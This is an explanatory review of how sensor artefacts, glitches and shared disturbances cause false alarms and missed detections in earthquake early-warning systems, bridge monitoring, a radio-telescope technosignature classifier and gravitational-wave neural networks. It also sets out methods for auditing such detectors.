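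An auditor could test for this shortcut by giving the network noise from Japanese stations. They could also train a new network on only the second before each trigger, much as Maguolo and Nanni trained one on X-rays without lungs.

Meier and colleagues also warn that performance may fall at new stations with unusual noise. *RECOVAR* (2024) tests performance on unfamiliar data more directly, by training a detector on one collection of recordings and testing it on another. It also uses continuous recordings, in which fewer than 1% of windows contain an earthquake. In STEAD, a common public collection, 88.6% of windows contain one, so accuracy there is a poor guide to performance on continuous recordings. If 1% of windows contain an earthquake and a detector is right 99% of the time both on windows with earthquakes and on those without, half of its detections are false.

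*Generalized Neural Networks for Real-Time Earthquake Early Warning* (2023) applied neural networks to 130 earthquakes in Japan and northern California, recorded by varying numbers of stations. Its error figures are for distance, depth and magnitude, not false alarms. According to *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), researchers have paid comparatively little attention to detectors that lose channels or receive unusually noisy data. No published audit seems to give an earthquake classifier's false-alarm rate for each kind of instrument fault, including calibration pulses.

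### Android's three false alerts

Phone accelerometers are much less sensitive than seismometers, but there are far more of them. In the Turkish earthquake, 560 phones within 30 km of the epicentre detected the shaking, while only two seismic stations were that close.

Dumé (2025), in *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*, explains that a stationary phone monitors its accelerometer for the kind of sudden increase that a P or S wave causes. If it detects one, it sends the measurements and its approximate location to Google, whose servers search for an earthquake that would explain the signals from all the phones. Timmer (2025), in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, adds that the servers ignore events detected by only a few phones and compare the rest with a model of how seismic waves spread.

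In these descriptions, the phone uses a detection rule as its trigger and the servers use a physical model as their test. Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, likewise quotes Mousavi on using wave physics and the pattern of triggered phones. None of the three accounts mentions a trained classifier. The system may contain one, but its known false alerts are better evidence about shared artefacts than about neural networks.

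*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years. Mousavi and colleagues give a total of 11,231, which fits 36 months at that rate, although they date the total to April 2025, four years after the launch. According to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*, the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, of which three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made phones vibrate caused the third.

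The number of alerted events is less certain than the number of false alerts. The *Science* abstract gives about 60 events a month, or about 2,160 in three years, while the other total is 1,279. The three false alerts are 0.14% of the first total and 0.23% of the second. Using 1,279, the 95% upper limit on the false share is about 0.6% (7.75/1,279), if the events are independent and the software stays the same.

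Neither Live Science nor Timmer gives the number of storms that shook many phones without causing an alert. Temko and colleagues' count of false seizure alarms similarly leaves out artefacts that caused no alarm.

Timmer reports that Google improved its model of sound waves after the thunderstorms. It also made sure its alerts do not vibrate the phones, because the vibration would spoil the measurements the system needs to refine its estimate.

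The count does not include another false alert, on 14 February 2025, when phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports no record of seismic activity in the region. Google said it had detected phone signals near the coast, but 9to5Google reported at the time that the cause was unclear.

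Mousavi and colleagues' figure of 99% precision for the Turkish earthquake compares the area that received alerts with the area that shook, using the number of people living in each. Because the earthquake was real, the figure does not measure false alerts from thunder or notifications.

A disturbance that affects many phones can hide an earthquake as well as imitate one. About two minutes after the main earthquake, the system estimated an aftershock at magnitude 4.13 and sent no alert, while other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that fewer phones may have detected the aftershock because people were handling them after the first alert. Lingering vibrations from the main earthquake also obscured the aftershock's start.

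### When several sensors agree on an artefact

Suppose that four stations stand 5, 15, 25 and 35 km from the point where an earthquake starts, and that each needs three seconds of P wave to decide. Each station also reports a false earthquake once a day, at random. The system sends an alert if k of the four stations report within ten seconds of one another. If r is the number of false reports per station per day and τ is ten seconds expressed in days, the number of false alerts a day is approximately

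C(4, k) · k · r · (rτ)^(k − 1)

C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the four stations. Any of the k stations can report first, and each of the others must then report within ten seconds. The table does not account for the earthquake's depth or the time needed to send the alert.

| Stations that must agree | Time until the alert | Distance the S wave has travelled | False alerts from independent artefacts |
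|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 s | 13 km | 4 a day |
| 2 | 5.5 s | 19 km | 1 in 2 years |
| 3 | 7.2 s | 25 km | 1 in 17,000 years |
| 4 | 8.8 s | 31 km | 1 in 440 million years |

Suppose that once a year an explosion shakes all four stations within ten seconds. This adds one false alert a year to every row. Requiring four stations instead of two then lowers the total only from about 1.5 to 1 a year, while the blind zone's area grows to more than two and a half times its size. An auditor who multiplied the stations' separate error rates would miss nearly all of the remaining false alerts.

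*A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) describes Earthquake Network, an app that sent about 30 vibration signals unrelated to earthquakes from each phone every day. In a town with 1,000 such phones, the server would receive one about every three seconds. If the signals were independent, ten would arrive within five seconds every few days, but twenty almost never would. But a thunderclap that shook a third of the phones would produce more than 300 signals.

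The timing of signals can expose some shared artefacts. Sound takes about 29 seconds to travel 10 km, while a P wave takes less than two. A mass notification may reach phones across a whole region at nearly the same moment, with no wave spreading from a centre. Waves from a distant earthquake come up steeply, so they seem to cross the network faster than local waves. Meier and colleagues suggest rejecting signals that cross it too fast. All these checks need sensors some distance apart, and the system must wait for the signal to reach them.

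Timing helps less with explosions, because they send out real seismic waves. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports that in October 2024, Israel's alert system classified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and warned more than a million people. The instruments had measured the ground motion correctly. To prevent such alerts, a classifier would have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the shape of the waves, or the army would have to tell the system's operators about the blast beforehand.

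More stations would shorten the wait for stations to agree. In simulations of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in 2023, *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* found that a common alert algorithm with a dense network could send its first alert after four seconds. Some systems also require similar motion at neighbouring stations. The one in *Earthquake Early Warning System for Izmir, Western Anatolia, Türkiye* does this, and gave about 18 seconds of warning in a test on a 2017 earthquake. That requirement should reject vibration from a lorry beside one station, but an explosion may well produce similar motion at several.

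An auditor should test such a system by replaying recordings of thunderstorms, explosions and distant earthquakes from all the sensors together, keeping the original delays between sensors. Injecting artefacts into each station at random times would test only the independent case in the table.

### Sensor faults that look like a damaged bridge

Engineers monitor a bridge by measuring its natural frequencies, at which it vibrates most easily, and its mode shapes, the patterns in which it bends at those frequencies. For a simple structure with stiffness k and mass m, the natural frequency is

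f = (1/2π) · √(k/m)

A 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by about 5%. Local damage also makes the deck bend more sharply near the damage. If φᵢ is the size of the movement at sensor i and h is the distance between sensors, the curvature there is approximately

κᵢ = (φᵢ₋₁ − 2φᵢ + φᵢ₊₁) / h²

Suppose the correct readings at three neighbouring sensors are 0.95, 1.00 and 0.95, with h = 1. The curvature at the middle sensor is then −0.10. If that sensor reads 5% too high, the calculated curvature doubles to −0.20, as if the deck had lost half its stiffness at that point.

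A faulty sensor can also hide damage. *Dependable Structural Health Monitoring Using Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) describes an experiment with a fault at the fifth sensor and damage near the tenth. The paper's method identified the faulty sensor and reconstructed its signal. Without the reconstruction, the system would have missed the damage. The experiment tested fault detection and signal recovery, not a trained damage classifier.

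The common faults affect the data in different ways:

| Fault | What the recording contains | How it can pass for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A gap or a run of zeros | Zeros lower the average vibration, as if the bridge responded differently |
| Spike | One or a few extreme values | It resembles the impact of a loose or broken part |
| Drift | A baseline that wanders slowly | In a displacement record, it resembles movement of a support |
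| Trend | A steady rise or fall | In a displacement record, it resembles sagging |
| Square wave | Jumps between two levels | It adds frequencies that the healthy bridge lacks |

Small errors can become large if software calculates displacement from acceleration. An uncorrected constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared produces 1.8 metres of false movement in one minute.

*Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) provides simulated recordings with seven kinds of sensor fault, including drift, spikes and detached cables. An auditor could add each fault to recordings from the undamaged structure and count a classifier's false alarms, then repeat the test on the damaged structure to count missed damage. No published study seems to have done this with a trained damage classifier and reported both rates, although one may exist in such a large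 field.

Studies that train a network to identify sensor faults don't measure how often those faults cause false damage reports. A fault classifier might recognise 99% of drifting sensors, while the damage classifier used alongside it reports the other 1% as cracks.

In the benchmark, spikes and momentary cable detachments each affect a single recording, and the other faults last 5 to 25 recordings. A monitor that waited for 26 abnormal recordings in a row before reporting damage would pass a test with any one of these faults. The benchmark does not simulate loosening sensor mounts or the effect of temperature on them. A real mount may stay loose for months, so an auditor should add faults that never end.

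Sensors on a bridge may also share a power supply or a data logger, the device that stores their measurements. If the logger's clock runs fast, every frequency it records seems too low by the same proportion, so comparing neighbouring sensors on that logger will not reveal the error. A clock that runs 5% fast makes an undamaged bridge seem to have lost about 10% of its stiffness, though clock errors are usually much smaller. The auditor can test for this kind of failure by applying the same fault to every sensor on one logger at once.

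## A radio-telescope classifier tested with 15,000 artificial signals

Astronomers use neural networks to help find radio signals from extraterrestrial technology among millions of signals from human equipment. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, October 2026) tested one such network by adding 15,000 artificial signals to real recordings from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The network is not safety-critical, but the study gives error rates for each kind of artefact at each intensity, which published tests of earthquake and bridge classifiers seem to lack.

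### On-target and off-target recordings

The telescope's software turns each recording into a spectrogram, a picture with frequency on one axis and time on the other. Researchers mostly look for narrow lines, because known natural sources spread their energy over a wider range of frequencies. The line should also slope, because the Earth and the transmitter's planet both move, making the frequency drift like the pitch of a passing siren.

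Phones, wifi routers and satellites also produce narrow lines. To recognise this interference, the search programme Breakthrough Listen switches the telescope between stars. According to HeroX's *SETI Breakthrough Listen*, it records the target star for five minutes, then another star for five minutes, and repeats this until it has three on-target and three off-target recordings. A signal from a transmitter near the target star appears only in the on-target recordings. Interference comes from much closer and leaks into the receiver wherever the dish points, so it usually appears in all six. The sloping line from the Voyager 1 spacecraft, 20 billion kilometres away, disappears whenever the telescope points elsewhere, as expected for a distant transmitter.

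### The detector and the injections

In 2021, Breakthrough Listen held a public competition to build better detectors. The organisers had no confirmed alien signals, so they hid simulated ones in Green Bank recordings. Croft (2026), in *The Robots are Coming*, reports that more than 750 teams entered and that a leak in the test data forced a restart. Even after the restart, the winning entry exploited details of how the organisers had added the signals. Adding artificial signals can therefore leave traces that a classifier learns to detect.

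Imran trained an image-recognition network on the corrected competition data, following a public example, and then left it unchanged. The network uses only the three on-target recordings. He set the threshold so that 99% of 10,800 signal-free samples scored below it. At that threshold, the network detected 663 of 1,200 competition signals, a recall of 55.25%.

He then took 300 signal-free samples and added ten types of signal to each, at five intensities. He added the five types that represented genuine signals only to the on-target recordings, and the five that represented interference to all six recordings. Intensity is a line's peak brightness divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Even a line with an intensity of 0.25 can be detectable, because it continues through all 273 time steps of a recording. The table shows how often the network reported a signal. Drift is the number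 of frequency channels, out of 256, that a line crosses in one recording.

| Injected signal | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: straight line, drift 60 | 18.3% | 41.0% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Genuine: smooth curve | 45.3% | 53.3% | 34.0% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Genuine: S-shaped line | 25.3% | 57.0% | 75.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Genuine: pulsed line | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
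| Genuine: sweeping burst | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Interference: straight line, drift 45 | 46.0% | 62.7% | 30.7% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The other four types of interference were a line without drift, a set of parallel lines, an intermittent line and a broadband burst. The network reported at most 1.7% of the examples of each type, compared with 1.3% of the same backgrounds with nothing added, so these four types had almost no effect.

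Imran predicted that recall would fall as shapes became less familiar, and placed the S-shaped line in the middle of his ranking. It came first, with 90% recall at the highest intensity. But he had only assumed the shape was unfamiliar. The organisers had said that not all their signals were straight lines, so the network may have seen something similar in training.

The 62.7% is the highest of five results for that type, and Imran considers it comparable to the baseline recall of 55.25% rather than reliably higher.

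### What a curve of recall against intensity shows

A detector should find strong signals more often than weak ones. In the simplest case, noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to a signal of strength s, and the detector reports anything above t:

recall(s) = Φ(s − t)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recall is 50% when the signal's strength equals the threshold, 84% one unit above it and 98% two units above it. In this model noise can never make recall fall as signal strength increases, so such a fall points to a fault elsewhere in the system.

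In an earlier test, a team at the Molonglo radio telescope in Australia injected about 2,000 artificial radio bursts and appeared to miss 10% of them, including many very strong ones. Keane and Walker (2019), in *Fast Radio Burst Injection Tests*, calculated that the search should miss almost nothing above a strength of about 13, so they examined the strong bursts that it had missed. Many had never been searched because the telescope was not observing as scheduled. An overly strict filter had rejected others, and interference had hidden most of the rest. The last one was in an incomplete block of data at the end of a recording, and the software had discarded that block without a warning. Keane and Walker could not have identified these causes from the overall recall of 90% alone.

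*A Search for Technosignatures Around 31 Sun-like Stars* (2020) describes a conventional search at Green Bank that performed as expected, recovering 92.64% of its injected signals and about 3% more of the strong ones.

For most of the shapes it could detect, Imran's network missed more signals as their intensity increased. He also injected a nearly vertical line of the kind it had been trained on, 100 times at each intensity. Recall fell from 59% at intensity 0.5 to 9% at intensity 4, a drop that can't be seen in the competition's average of 55.25%.

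Averages also hide where the false alarms occur. Over all types and intensities, the network accepted 502 of 7,500 interference injections (6.7%), and the sloping line caused 434 of them. An auditor who tested that line only at intensity 4, where it is easiest to see, would have measured a false-alarm rate of 2% and missed the higher rate at other intensities.

### Why bright lines might be missed

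Imran could not explain the fall, but he suggests two possible causes. The competition organisers rescaled each sample after adding a signal, which made the background around a bright signal dimmer. Imran did not rescale his samples, so his bright injections may have looked unlike anything in the training data.

A line of intensity 4 with the width he used would raise the standard deviation of a whole six-recording sample by about 3%, so rescaling would have changed the sample very little. That change seems too small to have reduced recall from 59% to 9%, although neural networks can be sensitive to small changes.

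He also suggests that the interference in the training data was brighter than the simulated signals, so the network learned to treat brightness as a sign of interference. The S-shaped line is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because it had the same total energy as the steep straight line at each intensity, yet its recall kept rising. The network may have learned to classify bright lines as interference only when they are straight or gently curved, as much interference is. A good first check would be to compare the brightness of signals and interference in the training data.

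Adding the bright, steep straight line (intensity 4) raised the network's score in 94% of samples, but usually by too little to reach the threshold. The median increase was 0.022, compared with 0.049 at intensity 0.5.

### Shape without origin

If a transmitter near the target star and one on Earth produce identical lines in the on-target recordings, the network must give both the same score. More training can't change this, because only the off-target recordings distinguish the two cases, and the network never receives them.

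The label "interference" therefore had no effect on the network's answers. If Imran had added the line with a drift of 45 to the on-target recordings alone, every score would have been the same, and the 62.7% would have counted as recall. The network also rejected the line without drift because of its appearance, so this correct answer doesn't show that the network can recognise a signal from Earth.

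An auditor can find this kind of fault before running any test by listing the classifier's inputs and checking which would differ between the target and the artefact. For example, a bearing monitor with one vibration sensor can't distinguish a damaged bearing from a neighbouring machine that produces the same vibration at the sensor.

The number of false alarms in a survey depends on how common such interference is, so it can't be predicted from the 62.7% alone. Such interference was probably rare in the competition data. The network reported signals in only 1% of the signal-free samples, which contained whatever interference the telescope had picked up. If it accepts 62.7% of sloping lines at intensity 0.5, then at most about 1.6% of those samples contained such a line. These lines may be more common at other frequencies or in other years.

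### The filter that removed nearly everything

Imran tried to repair the detector without retraining it. Whenever the network detected a signal, a filter compared the on-target and off-target recordings and could reject the detection. For each frequency channel, the filter averaged the brightness over time in each set, subtracted one average from the other, and smoothed the result over nine channels. It kept the detection if the largest difference exceeded 1.0266, a value that only 1% of signal-free backgrounds exceeded.

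The filter lowered the false-alarm rate for sloping interference at intensity 0.5 from 62.7% to 0.7% (from 188 to 2 of 300). But across all types and intensities, it kept only 25 of 1,775 genuine detections (1.4%) and 6 of 502 false ones (1.2%). It therefore failed the test Imran had set beforehand, which required it to lower the false-alarm rate and reduce recall by no more than ten percentage points. A quality gate in a hospital also needs to be tested for both false alarms and lost recall.

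Both percentages are close to the 1% of empty backgrounds that pass the filter by design, so the filter was hardly responding to the injected signals at all. The reason is the averaging over time. A line that drifts across D channels spends only a short time in each, and adds to each channel's average only a fraction

1.2 · √(2π) / D ≈ 3 / D

of its intensity. For a drift of 60 channels, the fraction is 0.05. Even at intensity 4, such a line adds only 0.2, far below the required 1.03. This calculation could have ruled out the filter for steep lines before Imran ran it.

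Lowering the filter's threshold would not have solved the problem, because the on-off difference had an AUC of only 0.60 for separating genuine detections from false alarms caused by the sloping interference.

A better filter would average along the line's path, as conventional search software does. A line of intensity 0.5 would then contribute its full 0.5, while averaging 273 independent noise values would reduce the noise to 1/√273, or about 0.06. Imran suggests this approach but did not test it. Real noise is less regular than this calculation assumes, and the filter would first have to find the path.

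### Searches that use the reference recordings

Most technosignature searches do use the off-target recordings, so Imran's false alarms are evidence about the public example he followed, not about the field. A common rule keeps a signal if it exceeds a detection threshold in the on-target recordings but not in the off-target ones. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2021) found 651 such events, but inspection showed that all of them also had off-target signals too faint to reach the threshold. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) instead compares the signal's strength in two telescope beams, one on the target and one off it, and examines signals with a ratio above 4. The ratio takes into account faint off-target signals that a yes-or-no threshold would ignore.

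*A Machine Learning-based Direction-of-origin Filter for the Identification of Radio Frequency Interference* (Pinchuk and Margot, 2021) cites an earlier search in which the comparison failed for only 1.66% of signals but still left 96,940 to examine further. Pinchuk and Margot trained a network on pairs of spectrograms to decide whether the signal in one also appears in the other. Its precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) was 99.15% and its recall 97.81%. Used after the conventional filters, it reduced the number of signals for visual inspection by a factor of 6 to 16 in ordinary conditions.

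*A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (2023) also trained its classifier to look for the on-off pattern and found eight promising signals that earlier searches had missed. None reappeared when astronomers observed the stars again, according to Croft.

The right on-off pattern doesn't prove that a signal came from the target. In April 2019, the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded a signal that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) traced it to local interference whose strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's pointing. They found dozens of similar signals at related frequencies. Factories could have the same problem if a pump runs only when the machine under test is running, because a reference recording made with the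 machine off will not contain the pump's vibration.

### One network and 300 backgrounds

Imran trained the network once, from one random starting point, so another training run might produce different faults. All 15,000 injections used the same 300 backgrounds, which makes comparisons between shapes fairer but provides much less variety than 15,000 separate recordings would. About four in five of those backgrounds came from the network's training data, and the network had learned to score them low, so both recall and false alarms might be somewhat higher on new recordings.

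The injections were also simpler than real signals. Each on-target recording contained the same line starting at the same frequency, whereas a real drifting signal would have changed frequency in the minutes between recordings.

Ten artificial shapes also can't represent every signal or every kind of interference. Croft makes the same point about injection tests in general, and recommends that systems which delete rejected data in real time keep a small sample. People could then check it for signals nobody thought to simulate.

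## Gravitational-wave classifiers tested with detector glitches

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space. The ones that ground-based detectors have found come from pairs of black holes or neutron stars (very dense remnants of dead stars) that spiral together and merge. Glitches are far more common in the data than waves. Volunteers and software in a project called Gravity Spy have labelled many glitches by shape, so researchers can test a classifier on recorded artefacts of a known type.

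### What the detectors record

The two LIGO observatories, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, each send laser light along two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm and shortens the other. The detector records the strain, the difference in length divided by the length of an arm. A strain of 10⁻²¹, typical of a strong signal, changes the length of the arms by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. Virgo, in Italy, works in the same way.

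As two objects spiral inwards they circle each other faster, so the wave rises in frequency and strength until they merge. It then dies away in a brief ring-down. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, give a formula for how long the wave stays above a frequency f. With the physical constants written out, it is

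duration = 5 · (8πf)^(−8/3) · (GM/c³)^(−5/3)

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Above 20 cycles a second, the signal from two neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each lasts about 160 seconds. The signal from two black holes lasts about a second if each is 30 solar masses, and 0.4 seconds if each is 50.

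A blip is a glitch that lasts a small fraction of a second and covers a wide range of frequencies. Signals from the heaviest mergers last only a few cycles, so they can look much like blips. LIGO has many extra sensors that monitor the instrument and its surroundings, but *GSpyNetTree-O4* reports that they register nothing during most blips. The paper also reports that the LIGO detectors had about one glitch a minute early in the fourth observing run, and that more than 30% of the candidates in a recent catalogue had a glitch nearby.

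### Searching with predicted waves

The older search method, matched filtering, compares the data with a large bank of predicted waves, called templates. For data s and a template h, the program calculates the signal-to-noise ratio

ρ = (s|h) / √(h|h)

The bracket (s|h) multiplies the data by the template at each frequency, divides by the usual noise power there and adds up the results. This is the best linear filter for a known signal in steady Gaussian noise. But a very loud glitch can give a high ρ even if it matches the template poorly.

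A consistency test catches many of these cases. The program divides the template into p frequency bands, chosen so that a real signal contributes equally to ρ in each, and measures how unequal the contributions ρᵢ are:

χ² = p · Σ (ρᵢ − ρ/p)²

Suppose p is 4 and ρ is 8. A real signal contributes about 2 in each band, and noise alone makes χ² about 3 on average. A glitch that contributes 7, 1, 0 and 0 gives a χ² of 136, so the search can reject it. Blips are harder to reject because the templates for heavy mergers are short. Nagarajan and Messenger point out that the special tests for short glitches assume a particular glitch shape, so they catch only a small subset.

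The search also requires both observatories to detect the wave. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel from one to the other, so a real wave must reach them within that time. In the 30 days of data that Nagarajan and Messenger used, Hanford recorded 16,531 glitches and Livingston 28,739. If the glitches were independent, the expected number of pairs within 10 milliseconds of each other would be

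16,531 × 28,739 × 0.02 s / 2,592,000 s ≈ 3.7

This requirement removes nearly all the glitches, but the remaining pairs still cause more than one false alarm a month, the rate at which Nagarajan and Messenger compare search programs. PyCBC, a widely used matched-filtering program, therefore also checks whether the signal's strength and phase at the two sites fit a single wave.

### Shifting one detector's data in time

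Physicists can't shield a detector from gravitational waves, so they can't record background that is certain to contain none. To estimate the background, they shift one detector's data by, say, ten seconds relative to the other's and run the search again. A real wave's signals in the two detectors no longer line up, so any agreement between the detectors is accidental. A hundred different shifts of 30 days of data provide 3,000 days of background, or about eight years.

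The shifted data repeat the same glitches in new pairs, so beyond some point more shifts add little information, and no number of shifts can cover a glitch type that first appears next year. Shifting also separates any disturbance that affected both sites at once, so the estimate leaves out shared artefacts. A hospital could shift a patient's blood-pressure signal against the ECG to estimate how often unrelated artefacts coincide, but that estimate would also leave out artefacts shared by both signals.

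Time shifts can take a lot of computing when the search uses a neural network. A matched-filter search can analyse each detector's data once and then shift the two lists of detections, which takes little computing. A network that reads both detectors together has to process the data again after every shift. Nagarajan and Messenger's network, Sage, takes about 16 hours to process a month of data, so they estimate that measuring a rate of one false alarm in ten years would take about 80 days.

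### Recorded glitches that a network took for mergers

Krastev, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Parameter Estimation of Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron-Star Mergers*, trained a convolutional network to sort ten-second recordings from a single detector into black-hole mergers, neutron-star mergers and noise. They made the 144,000 training examples from real Livingston noise and added simulated mergers to two thirds of them.

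When tested on real signals, the network recognised all 11 mergers in the first catalogue, each with a probability above 99.5%. An earlier version, trained on computer-generated Gaussian noise, got three of the 11 wrong.

They then gave the network three types of recorded glitch from Gravity Spy: blips, Koi Fish (loud bursts that look like a fish in a spectrogram) and Scattered Light (stray laser light reflected from moving surfaces). It classified about 35% of them as mergers. If that rate held for other types of glitch, one detector with a glitch every minute would produce about 500 false alarms a day. Requiring a detection in the second detector as well would remove most of them.

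To fix the network, Krastev and colleagues added about 450 examples of each glitch type to the training data, labelled them as noise and trained it further. The network then classified all the test glitches correctly, but there were only 20 of each type. With no errors in 20 independent examples, the true error rate for that type could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. For all 60 test glitches together, the upper limit is about 5%, which would mean about 70 false alarms a day if there were one glitch a minute.

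The examples may not have been independent either. Light scattering can continue for hours when the ground is moving, so glitches from the same episode could end up in both the training and test data. Splitting the data by date would reduce this risk.

The retraining may also have made the network less sensitive to mergers, and Krastev and colleagues don't report its detection rates afterwards. They report that the network recognised 60 artificial black-hole mergers that LIGO staff had produced physically in the detectors, but not whether this was before or after the retraining. Nagarajan and Messenger saw a similar effect in Sage, which got worse at recognising weak signals during training, probably because it was learning to reject glitches that resembled them.

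### Simulated glitches and the frequency of the signal

Zhan, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The response of the Convolutional Neural Network to the transient noise*, used simulated glitches, which allowed them to vary one property at a time. They trained a network on black-hole mergers in simulated Gaussian noise, without any glitches. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, it detected 96.4% of mergers. They then tested it on 1,000 examples of each of three shapes:

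- a Gaussian glitch, which is a single smooth bump
- a sine-Gaussian glitch, an oscillation that grows and fades smoothly
- a ring-down glitch, an oscillation that starts suddenly and then dies away

The ring-down glitch has the formula

a(t) = a₀ · sin(2πf₀(t − t₀)) · e^(−(t − t₀)/2τ) for t ≥ t₀

Here a₀ sets its strength, f₀ is its frequency, t₀ is its start and τ sets how slowly it fades.

Overall, the Gaussian and sine-Gaussian glitches caused about as many false alarms as plain noise, and the ring-downs caused far more. The network made most of its mistakes on ring-downs that faded within a few cycles. But sine-Gaussian glitches also caused more false alarms between 40 and 300 cycles a second, where the mergers in the training data had most of their energy. Zhan and colleagues report that the network may misclassify more than 30% of glitches in the signal's frequency range as mergers.

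The oscillating glitches in the test had frequencies spread evenly between 40 and 1,500 cycles a second, so about 18% fell in the range where the network was vulnerable. If the network accepted 30% of glitches in that range and none outside it, the average false-alarm rate would be only about 5%. An auditor should therefore report false alarms by frequency, or test with the frequencies that real glitches have.

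A further experiment suggests why frequency mattered. The researchers filtered merger signals to keep only frequencies of 30 to 60 cycles a second, which removed the merger itself and left the approach to it. The network still reported a signal in 91.4% of cases. It did not need the whole rising pattern, so a glitch that resembled one part of it could trigger a false detection.

They also tried a repair that required no glitches, adding inverted merger signals to the training data and labelling them as noise. "Inverted" probably means reversed in time, because a merger signal turned upside down is still a possible merger signal. The network then recognised about 5% more of the ring-downs as noise, but about 1% fewer of the other two shapes. The gain was modest, but it didn't depend on knowing the glitch types in advance.

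### Leaving a glitch type out of training

Krastev and colleagues tested their repair only on the glitch types they had added. The network may have learned a general difference between glitches and mergers, or only how to recognise three shapes. Either would give a perfect score on those three, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle a fourth. Zhan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to add every type, because LIGO has so many.

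An auditor can distinguish the two explanations by leaving a known type out of training and treating it as new:

1. Group similar glitch types into families.
2. Remove one family from all the training data, including the recordings labelled as noise.
3. Train a new network from the beginning, because one that has already seen the family can't forget it reliably.
4. Set its threshold to give the usual false-alarm rate on background without glitches, and check that it still detects injected mergers.
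5. Measure how often the removed family causes a false alarm, and compare this with a network trained on every family.
6. Repeat the procedure for each of the other families.

The first step matters because Gravity Spy's types overlap. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) describes VIGILant, a program whose developers merged several types because they couldn't tell them apart. They also found that blips look very similar to Tomte glitches, another short type. If an auditor removed Tomte glitches from the training data but left blips in, the Tomte glitches would hardly be new to the network. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because mislabelled examples of the removed family stay in the training data.

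The auditor needs 299 independent examples without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a removed family cause false alarms. The number of families also limits the conclusion. Gravity Spy used 22 labels for the Virgo data behind VIGILant. Even if all 22 were separate families and a network passed the test on each, it could still fail on up to 13% of future types. That limit also assumes that future types are similar in variety to known ones. An automated search for inputs that fool the network can find shapes outside any such collection.

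VIGILant's developers ran part of this test. Their program sorts recordings into seven classes, including one for recordings without a glitch, but doesn't look for mergers. Staff at Virgo have used it daily since the last part of the fourth observing run. On ordinary test data, it correctly classified 98.3% of 1,679 recordings, and many of the 28 apparent errors were due to wrong labels. It reports low confidence when its highest class probability is below 0.8543, which happened for 2.7% of the test data.

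The developers then gave it 100 examples each of two types that they had left out of training:

| Type of recording | Reported as low confidence | Assigned to a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| Lines near 50 cycles a second | 38% | 62% |
| Round shapes near 32 cycles a second | 29% | 71% |

The low-confidence label was useful because it was more than ten times as common for unfamiliar glitches as for familiar ones, but about two thirds of the unfamiliar glitches did not receive it. The difference between 38% and 29% could be due to chance, with only 100 examples of each. VIGILant assigned many of the 50-cycle lines to the class for recordings without a glitch. This error is particularly bad because nobody would then look for the cause.

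A higher threshold would flag more unfamiliar glitches but also more familiar ones. A confidence threshold of 0.99965 would send a quarter of the ordinary test recordings to staff for checking. The developers conclude that a separate method should look for unfamiliar glitches. Their result doesn't measure the false-alarm rate of a merger detector, but Krastev's network also has to choose among fixed classes with a softmax, so it could well be just as confident about a new glitch.

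### How Sage handles glitches

Nagarajan and Messenger designed Sage to avoid 11 biases that they found in earlier networks. For example, some networks read only a second or so of data, which cuts off most of the signal from lighter black holes. Others may learn little about rare glitches because the training data contains so few of them.

Sage takes 12 seconds of data from both LIGO detectors as input. Nagarajan and Messenger trained it on 80 million examples, half of them noise, and tested it on a different month of real data with injected mergers. The table shows how many mergers each program found. AresGW is an earlier neural network. To vary the training noise, Nagarajan and Messenger used the noise spectra (the noise power at each frequency) of the test month for one version of Sage, and only those of the training months for the other.

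| Program | Mergers found at 10 false alarms a month | Mergers found at 1 a month |
|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 4,364 | 3,857 |
| AresGW | 3,878 | 2,893 |
| Sage, with spectra from the test month | 4,760 | 4,290 |
| Sage, with spectra from the training months | 4,731 | 3,306 |

In the headline result, Sage found 11.2% more mergers than PyCBC at one false alarm a month, but only the version with spectra from the test month did so. Nagarajan and Messenger argue that this version benefited from more varied noise rather than from its overlap with the test data. They also tried five saved versions of each trained network on the test month and kept the one that found the most mergers, which makes the result look better than it would on new data.

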